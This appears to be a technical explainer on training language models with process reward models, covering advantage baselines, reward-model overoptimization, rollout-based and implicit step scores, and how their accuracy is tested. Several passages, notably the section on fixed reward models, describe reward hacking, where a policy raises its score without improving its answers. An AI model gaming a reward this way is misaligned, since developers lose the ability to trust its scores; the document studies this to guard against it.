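# Updating step-level reward models while a language model is trained with reinforcement learning

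## Outcome rewards, step rewards and why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's reasoning, such as each line of a solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers from a deployed language model. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a stage of training where a language model writes answers, gets a score for each and learns to favour answers like those that scored well. The language model being trained is called the policy.

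A PRM used as a reward becomes less reliable during training because it learned from a sample of answers, and the policy changes and starts to write different ones. Developers could refit the PRM during training on the policy's recent answers, but that seemed to require new labels for every step, which would be prohibitively expensive. Some newer methods need only labels that record whether the final answer was right. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, PRIME. Much of this work concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer.

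### One training iteration

In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several complete responses, or rollouts, to each. An answer checker marks each rollout right or wrong by comparing the final answer with a key or by running the submitted code against tests. The program uses these marks to compute an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better the rollout did than some baseline. For every token (a word or fragment of a word), the program then moves the policy's weights in the direction that makes the token more probable, in proportion to the rollout's advantage. If the advantage is negative, the weights move the opposite way and the token becomes less probable. The next round starts with the updated policy.

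*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps and wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions at each step. The only rewards came from rule-based checks of the answer and its format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The baseline deserves a closer look, because every method in this field needs one. A simple choice is the leave-one-out baseline, or RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took over from earlier work by Kool and colleagues (2019) and applied to language models. Each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. For G rollouts, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes it out, the advantage of rollout i is

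A_i = r_i − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1).

If four rollouts have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first has a baseline of (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = +2/3. The second has a baseline of (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

| Rollout | Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
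| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a rollout out of its own baseline makes the estimate of the update unbiased, because the baseline is then independent of what that rollout did. Rare successes get larger advantages. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

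The last column of the table uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, here 1/2, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, also 1/2. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older method that requires more computation because it trains a second network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward from any point in a response. It uses these predictions to compute advantages.

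PPO and GRPO both use a clipped update to handle responses generated by an older version of the policy. DeepSeek-AI, for example, generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed 15 times by the last batch. Both methods compute the ratio of a response's (or token's) probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. With a clip range of 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once it falls below 0.8.

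### Credit for responses and credit for steps

The right-or-wrong mark used so far is an outcome reward, a single number for the whole rollout. A checker or an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained to score complete responses, can supply it. Process rewards score individual steps, or even tokens, within the rollout. A process reward model (PRM) usually reads the problem and the solution up to some step and returns a number between 0 and 1 for that step.

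To see what the difference amounts to, take a small problem. A rectangle has a perimeter of 30 and is twice as long as it is wide; what is its area? The answer is 50. One rollout runs as follows:

1. Call the width w, so the length is 2w.
2. The perimeter is 6w, so 6w = 30.
3. So w = 6.
4. The length is 2 × 6 = 12.
5. The area is 6 × 12 = 72.

The mistake is in step 3. The checker compares 72 with 50 and returns 0, and if this is rollout 2 in the table, every token in it receives −2/3. The update therefore makes the correct steps 1 and 2 less likely, along with the faulty division. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation methods, lists this credit assignment problem among the limitations of GRPO. A rollout can also reach 50 through two mistakes that cancel out, and then every token in it receives +2/3, including those in the faulty steps. Cui and colleagues name such spurious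 solutions as one of three problems with outcome rewards, along with credit assignment and poor sample efficiency.

Outcome rewards push the model in the right direction on average, at least in this example. Steps 1 and 2 probably also begin the successful rollouts, where they receive +2/3, while "w = 6" appears almost entirely in failures. Over enough rollouts, the penalty therefore falls mainly on "w = 6". The drawback is the number of rollouts this takes, which grows with the length of the response because a single reward then has to cover hundreds of steps.

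PPO's value model makes a prediction at every token, but it has not worked well for long reasoning. DeepSeek-AI points out that long responses often revise or contradict their earlier parts, which makes the final reward very hard to predict from the first part. In the company's comparison on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the parameter λ had its usual value of 0.95. PPO nearly caught up at λ = 1, where it relies on observed rewards and uses the value model only as a baseline.

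Now suppose a PRM gives step 3 a reward of −1 and the other steps 0. In the standard formula, which Cui and colleagues set out, a step's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, minus a baseline. If we ignore the baseline and set γ to 1, steps 1, 2 and 3 each have an advantage of −1, and steps 4 and 5 have 0. If γ is 0.5, the first three have −0.25, −0.5 and −1. The step reward therefore limits the penalty to the first three steps, and how well it singles out step 3 depends partly on the formula that turns rewards into advantages.

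Step supervision for language models goes back to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Lightman's group produced the dataset PRM800K by having people check mathematical solutions step by step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how automatic labelling followed and how the resulting models were first used mostly to rank finished answers. Ranking is less demanding on a reward model than reinforcement learning because it leaves the policy unchanged.

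### What happens to a reward model that stays fixed

A reward model learns from responses written by a policy, usually the starting one. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from, which is called distribution shift. This shift does more harm than random changes to the policy would, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. When the reward rises but the responses do not improve, the policy is reward hacking.

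Suppose that one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses is bad but the reward model wrongly scores it 1, and that the model correctly scores all other responses 0. The reward model is then 99.9% accurate on the starting policy's responses. Developers train the policy to maximise the score minus 0.1 times its KL divergence from the starting policy (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The best policy under that objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/0.1) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Before rescaling, the probability of the bad responses grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so they make up about 96% of the trained policy's responses. The reward model has not changed, but its accuracy on the policy's current responses has fallen to about 4%.

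Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much at this scale, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then froze them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the gold and proxy scores during optimisation.

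The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). If the formula still holds that far out, the policy is back at its starting score once d reaches e times, or about 2.7 times, the peak distance. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the formula is d(α − βd), again a rise and a fall.

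Several of their secondary findings are relevant to possible remedies. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and so did more data. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, acted like early stopping in their setting because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while one pass over four times as many labelled comparisons improved it substantially.

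Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy does not explain the fall in true reward. If the true reward is also normally distributed and the noise has the same variance, the true reward rises by half a point on average for every point the proxy gains. Gao and colleagues conclude that either less well-behaved noise or another mechanism must cause the fall. Cui and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift.

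The reward models in that study scored whole responses to general instructions, and their training labels imitated human preferences. The study included no PRM trained on mathematics, so its result applies to step scores only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a PRM is also a learned proxy and gives the policy many more scores per response to exploit.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They derive that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion, fit the law closely, though they used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy rather than reinforcement learning.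 Because of the logarithm, collecting ten times as many comparisons in advance justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. However, the proof assumes that the pairs for comparison are chosen with no knowledge of the rewards. Labelling what the policy writes after some training breaks that assumption, because earlier rewards have shaped those responses, so the limit need not hold for a reward model that keeps receiving such labels.

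### Refitting, and why it looked impractical

In the hypothetical example above, the bad kind of response made up one in a thousand responses when the reward model was trained. After reinforcement learning, it makes up nearly everything the policy writes. A fresh sample of labelled rollouts would immediately reveal the fault if the labels capture it, and a reward model refitted on that sample would stop rewarding it. Cui and colleagues call for a reward model that changes along with the policy in this way, and they list three obstacles to doing this with PRMs.

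The first problem is that steps are hard to define. Reasoning isn't always divided into numbered lines, and even when it is, "correct" can mean more than one thing. Step 4 of the rectangle solution correctly multiplies 2 by 6 to get 12 but relies on a false premise, so a labeller could justify marking it either correct or incorrect. Wrong steps can also help when a response follows a wrong idea far enough to show that it fails and then rules it out.

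Refitting the reward model also multiplies the cost of labels. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced 512 responses per training step. If each had 20 reasoning steps, one training step would require some 10,000 judgements and the whole run more than 100 million, which is more than any team of annotators could make. Programs can estimate whether a step is good by finishing the solution from that point several times and counting the successes, but according to Cui and colleagues, this takes about ten times as many rollouts for each step. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes step annotation at scale as prohibitively expensive, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes precise step labels as difficult to obtain.

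The last obstacle is that the reward model needs its own data and training run before the policy's training can begin. Cui and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers used a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained on 618,000 in-house examples.

### DeepSeek-AI's verdict, and practice in 2026

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, giving three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labeling does not scale. Third, a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. The company concluded that the benefits were small compared with the added computation.

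This verdict is weaker evidence than it may seem. The passage gives reasons but no measurements, and DeepSeek-AI says its failures do not show that the approach cannot produce good reasoning models. It also grants that PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the report, notes that the abandoned attempts occurred only in the project's early stages. In the initial phase, the company was also working with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose AIME results did not improve at all under reinforcement learning. If the PRM trials took place in the same period, they provide little evidence about larger models.

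Reward hacking is the most serious objection to PRMs, but it also applies to outcome reward models. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward models of either kind in its rewards for reasoning. It did use a learned preference reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because it found that longer use may lead to hacking. It objects to retraining a reward model because of the resources required, and does not claim that a retrained model would fail. A way to refit the model with few resources would therefore answer much of the case against PRMs.

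Current practice is harder to establish. In early 2025 Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and had shown no meaningful progress with dense ones. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and trained verifiers for science and mathematics. In a comparison over 450 training steps, the trained verifiers beat plain answer matching by 2.0% on average. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference, and language-model judges grade research reports using rubrics. The report covers only one developer, so its methods may not be typical.

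Step rewards are also used to train agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as search engines. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) reports that agent training typically rewards success on the whole task, and that several recent studies add rewards for individual tool calls or take step scores from a language-model judge. A tool call has a clear beginning and end, which largely settles what counts as a step, but judging the call is still hard. Some researchers replace the judge with a symbolic program that verifies each action, but such programs are task-specific and work in controlled environments.

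## Learning step scores from final-answer labels

A checker that marks only final answers still provides evidence about individual steps. If most solutions that contain a step end in the right answer, the step is probably sound. Developers can turn this evidence into step scores in two main ways. They can make rollout estimates by continuing a solution from each step many times and counting how often the final answer is right. Or they can train a language model on the marks for whole responses, which makes it an implicit PRM, and compute step scores by comparing its probabilities with those of a second language model. Zheng and colleagues' survey lists other shortcuts, such as FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from the correctness of the final answer.

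### Rollout estimates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they give a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, and have it finish the solution N times. They call this model the completer. If a_1, …, a_N are the answers it reaches and a* is the correct one, then

soft estimate = (number of a_j equal to a*) / N,

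hard estimate = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise.

A PRM then learns to predict these labels from the text up to each step.

In the rectangle problem, if the completer starts after step 2, "6w = 30", and seven of its eight completions reach 50, the soft estimate is 7/8 and the hard estimate is 1. If it starts after the faulty step 3, "w = 6", and one of eight completions corrects the division and reaches 50, the soft estimate drops to 1/8. The hard estimate is still 1, so it labels the wrong step as correct.

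Both estimates approximate the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines as the prefix success probability. This probability can't be observed directly, and estimates from a few completions are imprecise. If the true probability is 50%, the soft estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

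The estimates also depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from solutions to grade-school problems in the GSM8K dataset and compared these labels with the automatic ones. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard estimate agreed with the human label 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they increased N, which they attributed to false positives. More completions do make false positives more likely. If a completer recovers from a faulty step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with four completions and a 57% chance with eight. The soft estimate kept getting closer to the human labels as N grew. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer gave much worse labels when its training data did not include the problems being labelled.

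Weak completers can also give correct steps a label of 0. If a completer solves a hard problem only once in 50 attempts, even when it starts from a correct step, all eight completions will fail 85% of the time.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object to the definition itself in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while rollouts estimate future success, which is what a value model does. They generated 860,000 solutions, labelled each step using eight completions, and had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge the same steps. The two methods agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of the solutions. A PRM trained on rollout estimates was slightly better than one trained on human labels at choosing among eight answers, but clearly worse at finding the first wrong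 step.

This objection matters less for reinforcement learning than for error-finding. A score that measures the chance of reaching a right answer is useful for training a policy to reach right answers, even if the score sometimes stays high after a mistake that is easy to repair. However, training on such a score will not teach the policy to avoid those mistakes.

Wang and colleagues kept their PRM fixed while using it to train a policy with PPO. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. With an outcome reward model instead, the policy reached 81.8% and 31.3%. They also used the PRM to choose among 256 answers to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH. Before the policy was trained with PPO, the PRM's choices were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote.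 After training, the figures were 41.1% for the PRM and 42.3% for the majority vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy, and they left repeated rounds of reward-model training to future work.

Repeating the labelling takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight completions after each step of a ten-step solution produces 80 completions. Those that start at later steps are shorter, so the total text is about as long as 36 full solutions. *SCAN* (2025) identifies heavy computation and high noise as the two main challenges of this kind of labelling.

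OmegaPRM, a variant that needs less computation, looks only for the first error. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), it uses binary search, testing the middle of a failed solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on. A ten-step solution then requires about four estimates instead of ten. If the completer repairs an early error, the search can place the error too late in the solution.

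### The implicit PRM

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores without any extra completions. They start with a reward for the whole response, as an ordinary outcome reward model does, but they define it through two language models:

r(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here y is the response, π_φ(y) is its probability under the reward model, and π_ref(y) is its probability under an unchanged reference model. The logarithm is natural, and β is a scaling constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. A response gets a positive reward if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does.

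The reward model learns from outcome labels alone. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the reward into a predicted chance of success, p = σ(r(y)). With l = 1 for a right answer and l = 0 for a wrong one, training reduces the cross-entropy loss

L = −[ l log p + (1 − l) log(1 − p) ],

which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened.

Step scores follow from the way language models assign probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

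r(y) = Σ_t β log( π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ),

where y_t is token t and y_<t stands for everything before it. Each term is the score of one token, and adding up the terms for a line of reasoning gives the score of that step. The token scores also remove the need to decide in advance where a step begins and ends.

The label does not show where the error is, and each training update changes the log-probability of every token in the response with the same weight, β(l − p). Differences between steps therefore emerge only across many responses, as they do when outcome rewards train a policy directly. The advantage of a reward model is that, once it has learned the pattern, it can give "w = 6" a low score in a single new response, before the policy has learned to avoid it.

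### A worked example

Suppose a response has three steps, and the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities for these steps are +10, −30 and +4. With β = 0.05, the scores are as follows.

| Step | Log-ratio | Step score | Running total | σ(running total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −30 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | +4 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The reward for the whole response is −0.8, which gives a predicted chance of success of about 0.31. If the answer is wrong, the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If it is right, the loss is −log(0.31), or 1.17, and the update is more than twice as strong.

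These large log-ratios are sums of small differences at each token. If each step has 40 tokens, a total of +10 means that each token is, on average, about 28% more probable under the reward model than under the reference model. A total of −30 means that each token is, on average, a little less than half as probable.

Step 3 could count as good because its own score is positive, or as bad because step 2 keeps the running total low. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), earlier implementations treated the sigmoid of the running total as the probability that the latest step is correct, which gives 0.31. Applying the sigmoid to the step's own score, as that paper also does, gives 0.55.

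### Why the running total can serve as a value

Call the running total after token t q_t. Yuan and colleagues prove that q_t summarises the rewards of all the complete responses that could follow from that point. To see why, divide the reward by β and exponentiate:

e^(r(y)/β) = π_φ(y) / π_ref(y).

The right-hand side is a product of two ratios, one for the tokens written so far, which equals e^(q_t/β), and one for the tokens still to come. Now let the reference model finish the response in every possible way, and average the product over these continuations. The ratio for the existing tokens does not change. A continuation c occurs with probability π_ref(c) and has the ratio π_φ(c)/π_ref(c), so it contributes π_φ(c) to the average. These contributions are the reward model's probabilities for all possible continuations, and they add up to 1. The average of the whole product is therefore e^(q_t/β),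 and taking logarithms gives

q_t = β log E_ref[ e^(r(y)/β) | y_≤t ],

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's continuations and y_≤t is the response so far. A step's score is the change in q, so it measures how much the step improved or damaged the response's prospects.

The proof assumes that each model's probabilities sum to 1, that responses eventually end, and that every continuation with nonzero probability under the reward model also has nonzero probability under the reference model. It doesn't use the outcome labels, so the identity would hold even for two untrained models, whose scores would be unrelated to whether an answer is right. q_t indicates the chance of a right answer only if the learned reward r is accurate on the possible continuations, including many that never appeared in the training data. The identity also concerns continuations written by the reference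 model, and a policy that has since improved may be more likely to reach a right answer from the same point.

q_t is an exponential average of the reward, not an exact expectation as Yuan and colleagues describe it, so it gives far more weight to high rewards than a plain average does. Suppose that one continuation in a hundred has a reward of 0 and the others have −1. The plain average is −0.99, but with β = 0.05, the exponential average is 0.05 × log(0.01), or about −0.23. The exponential average therefore greatly overrates a point from which the reference model nearly always fails.

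Yuan and colleagues also prove that q_t lies between the plain average and the maximum of the possible rewards, approaching the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. They liken these bounds to the soft and hard rollout estimates, and argue that a value in between could avoid the errors of both. This argument has a gap because both bounds use the reward model's own r, so if r is wrong, the bounds and everything between them are wrong too.

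The identity also limits how high the scores can go. Before the first token, q is 0, so e^(r/β) must average exactly 1 over the reference model's own responses to a problem. With β = 0.05, a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of e^10, which at most one in 22,000 of these responses can reach. Almost none of them can therefore get a predicted chance of success, σ(r), above 0.62, even for a problem that the reference model always solves. This means developers can't treat σ(r) as a reliable probability. The reward model can still rank these responses well by scoring the wrong ones far below zero. Responses from another model, or from a policy that has moved away from the reference model, can also score higher.

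*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) sets out the stricter conditions needed for a log-ratio to equal a change in the chance of success exactly. The responses a policy might write from a given point are split into those that end in a right answer and those that end in a wrong one, and each group has its own distribution over the next token. By Bayes' rule, the log of a token's probability in the first group divided by its probability in the second equals the change in the log-odds of success that the token brings. For example, a token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% has a log-ratio of log 4, or about 1.39. The implicit PRM does not meet these conditions, because its reference model produces both right and wrong responses and the outcome labels constrain only the total log-ratio for each response.

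The theory gives good reason to interpret the scores as values but does not guarantee that they are accurate, so the case for the implicit PRM depends on experiments.

### Results on MATH

Yuan and colleagues collected 33,000 mathematics problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and marked the final answers. They used the same Llama model as the reference model and as the starting point for the reward model. To test the reward model, they had three models of different strength write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The reward model scored every step, and they selected the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. With one solution per problem, the three models were right 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the time.

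They compared several losses for the same reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and NCA learn from pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same problem, while cross-entropy and KTO use each response separately. For comparison, they trained a PRM on rollout estimates, following Wang and colleagues, and another with AutoPSV, which labels steps using a verifier trained on outcomes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models and the three solution counts.

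| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1 |
| Llama's own log-probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |
| AutoPSV | 45.7 |
| PRM trained on rollout estimates | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy, right and wrong responses balanced for each problem | 49.0 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4 |
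| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |

The cross-entropy version, which is the easiest to use when a problem has only right or only wrong responses, beat rollout estimates by 0.6 points. A single accuracy near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this lead is too small to be clear evidence of an improvement. With the strongest of the three models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the cross-entropy version did worse than rollout estimates. Choosing among 64 of that model's solutions to each problem, it picked a right one 67.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for rollout estimates. The DPO version beat rollout estimates more consistently. On its own, the cross-entropy version did not beat a simple majority vote, but it gave the best results of all when its scores were used to weight the votes.

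Much of the improvement required no reward training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's log-probabilities, used without a reference model, raised the average from 39.1% to 45.8%. Cross-entropy training on 33,000 problems added another 2.6 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this model, which had already learned from human preferences, gives good steps high probabilities even without reward training. They could also drop the reference model when choosing answers with the DPO version, with no loss of accuracy.

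The clearest advantage of the implicit PRM is that it requires less computation. Collecting the labels and training the PRM took 38.8 times as many operations with rollout estimates, which fits the estimate above of 36 extra solutions' worth of text for each solution with ten steps. The abstract's claim that the implicit PRM outperforms the rollout baseline "using less than 1/38 of the training data" is misleading, because the figure comes from this comparison of computation and both reward models learned from the same problems and solutions.

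Yuan and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and three quarters of the problems, and separately on fewer solutions per problem. Accuracy generally rose with the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. The number of solutions seemed to matter more, though the trend was less regular for the 70-billion-parameter model. DPO did poorly with two solutions per problem, partly because the two were often both right or both wrong. Cross-entropy training still produced a useful reward model with a single solution per problem. Adding general or programming tasks did not help, and neither did replacing half of the solutions with ones from a different model.

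Extra step labels did not help either. Yuan and colleagues trained the finished DPO version further on step labels from their rollout estimates, and its average accuracy, calculated from the nine individual results, went from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The labels also came from the same answer checker as the outcome labels, so they may have contained little new information. Human labels, which record whether a step is correct regardless of where it leads, might have added more.

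This training made the reward model worse at solving problems itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the 500 problems before training, but only 28.6% after training with cross-entropy and 25.8% after DPO. This is probably because the loss depends only on how the reward model's probabilities compare with the reference model's for the responses in the training set. Training can reduce the loss by making wrong solutions much less probable, without moving that probability to good ones. Developers may therefore need separate models to get both a good policy and a good reward model of this kind.

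In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that rollout estimates had a clear advantage over an implicit PRM on agent tasks. They trained reward models on three environments (online shopping, household tasks and simulated science experiments) and tested them on nine kinds of task, most of which were new to the reward models. For each task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made five attempts and the reward model picked one. The average score was 52.7 with no reward model, 54.7 with an implicit PRM, and 61.5 with a reward model trained on estimates from a tree search, an elaborate form of rollout estimate. On the science experiments, the implicit PRM lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.4.

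Xia and colleagues used a slightly different method, fitting the implicit PRM with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy because most of their environments report partial progress. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the near tie on MATH may not carry over to other kinds of task.

### The cost of refitting during training

The two methods differ most when developers want to refit the reward model at every training iteration. Cui and colleagues timed the iterations of a 7-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs. In each iteration, the policy took 282 seconds to generate 1,024 responses, four for each of 256 problems. If each response had ten steps, labelling them with eight completions per step would require generating as much text as 36 more batches, which would take about 2.8 hours per iteration at the same speed. Binary search would reduce this considerably, but labelling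 would still take longer than the rest of the iteration. Labelling time also grows with the length of the reasoning, and with 20 steps per response the completions would amount to 76 extra batches.

Labelling the steps once, before training, would take less compute, but the labels would go out of date as the policy changes. Keeping them current would require repeatedly generating new completions with the latest policy.

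An implicit PRM needs only the responses and their right-or-wrong labels, which the training program has already collected to update the policy. *StepWiser* (2025) likewise describes easy online training as the major advantage of judges that learn from sparse outcome signals, but it leaves open whether extensive rollouts teach a judge more. In the runs that Cui and colleagues timed, updating the implicit PRM took 151 seconds, and a whole iteration took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds for training on outcome rewards alone.

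## How accurate these step scores are

Implicit PRMs are easy to refit, but this helps little if their step scores are wrong. Researchers check a PRM's scores in three ways, and the same model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Three tests

The best-of-N test, used above on MATH, measures how often the PRM picks a right answer from several candidates. A PRM can score well on this test without locating the errors in wrong answers, as long as it ranks those answers below the right ones.

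ProcessBench tests whether a model can name the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that the whole solution is correct. For the faulty rectangle solution, the right response is "step 3". According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark contains 3,400 cases, mostly competition and Olympiad problems, with step-by-step solutions in which people marked the errors. *ProcessBench* (2024) counts a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a gap that affects the solution's validity. Only the first error counts, so there is no need to judge later steps that rest on it.

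The benchmark's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on error-free ones, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A model with a = 34% and b = 48% gets an F1 of 39.8. A model that approves every solution has b = 100% but a = 0%, so its F1 is 0. PRMs that give each step a probability also need a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, treats the first step with a probability below 0.5 as the error.

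Researchers can also train a policy with the PRM as its reward and measure how good the policy becomes. This is the most relevant test for reinforcement learning, but each measurement takes a whole training run.

PRMs that score very differently on one of the first two tests can score almost the same on the other. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had ten PRMs choose among eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Averaged over three sets of problems, all ten chose correctly between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) included two of these PRMs in a ProcessBench comparison in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which learned from rollout estimates, had an F1 of 26.6 for finding errors, and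 Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which learned from human labels, had 56.5, although the two differed by only 0.4 percentage points in choosing answers.

### What outcome labels leave open

In the previous section's worked example, the response had step scores of +0.5, −1.5 and +0.2. The training loss depends only on their total, so other scores with the same total fit the label equally well.

| | Scores A | Scores B | Scores C |
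|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Step 2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Step 3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

All three columns predict a 0.31 chance of success and have the same loss. Column B overstates the difference between the first two steps, and column C assigns blame to the wrong step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes such step scores as "weakly identified".

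Other responses to the same problem narrow the range of possible step scores. The correct totals for every possible response would determine the step scores exactly, by the identity in the previous section, but the training set contains only a handful of responses per problem. The model has to generalise from these, and it may learn features that are only correlated with success, such as a certain layout.

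*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in scores for whole responses. The researchers compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which use one added layer to compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference data and loss. The implicit models were usually worse at ranking new responses of the kind they had trained on, and also worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. On mathematics and programming data, which differed from the training data in subject, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

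Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to superficial token-level cues. An explicit model gives similar scores to texts with similar internal representations, so raising one response's score tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit model raises a response's score by making its particular tokens more probable. Because next-token probabilities sum to 1, making "so" more probable makes some alternatives less probable, perhaps including "therefore". A paraphrase's score may then stay the same or fall.

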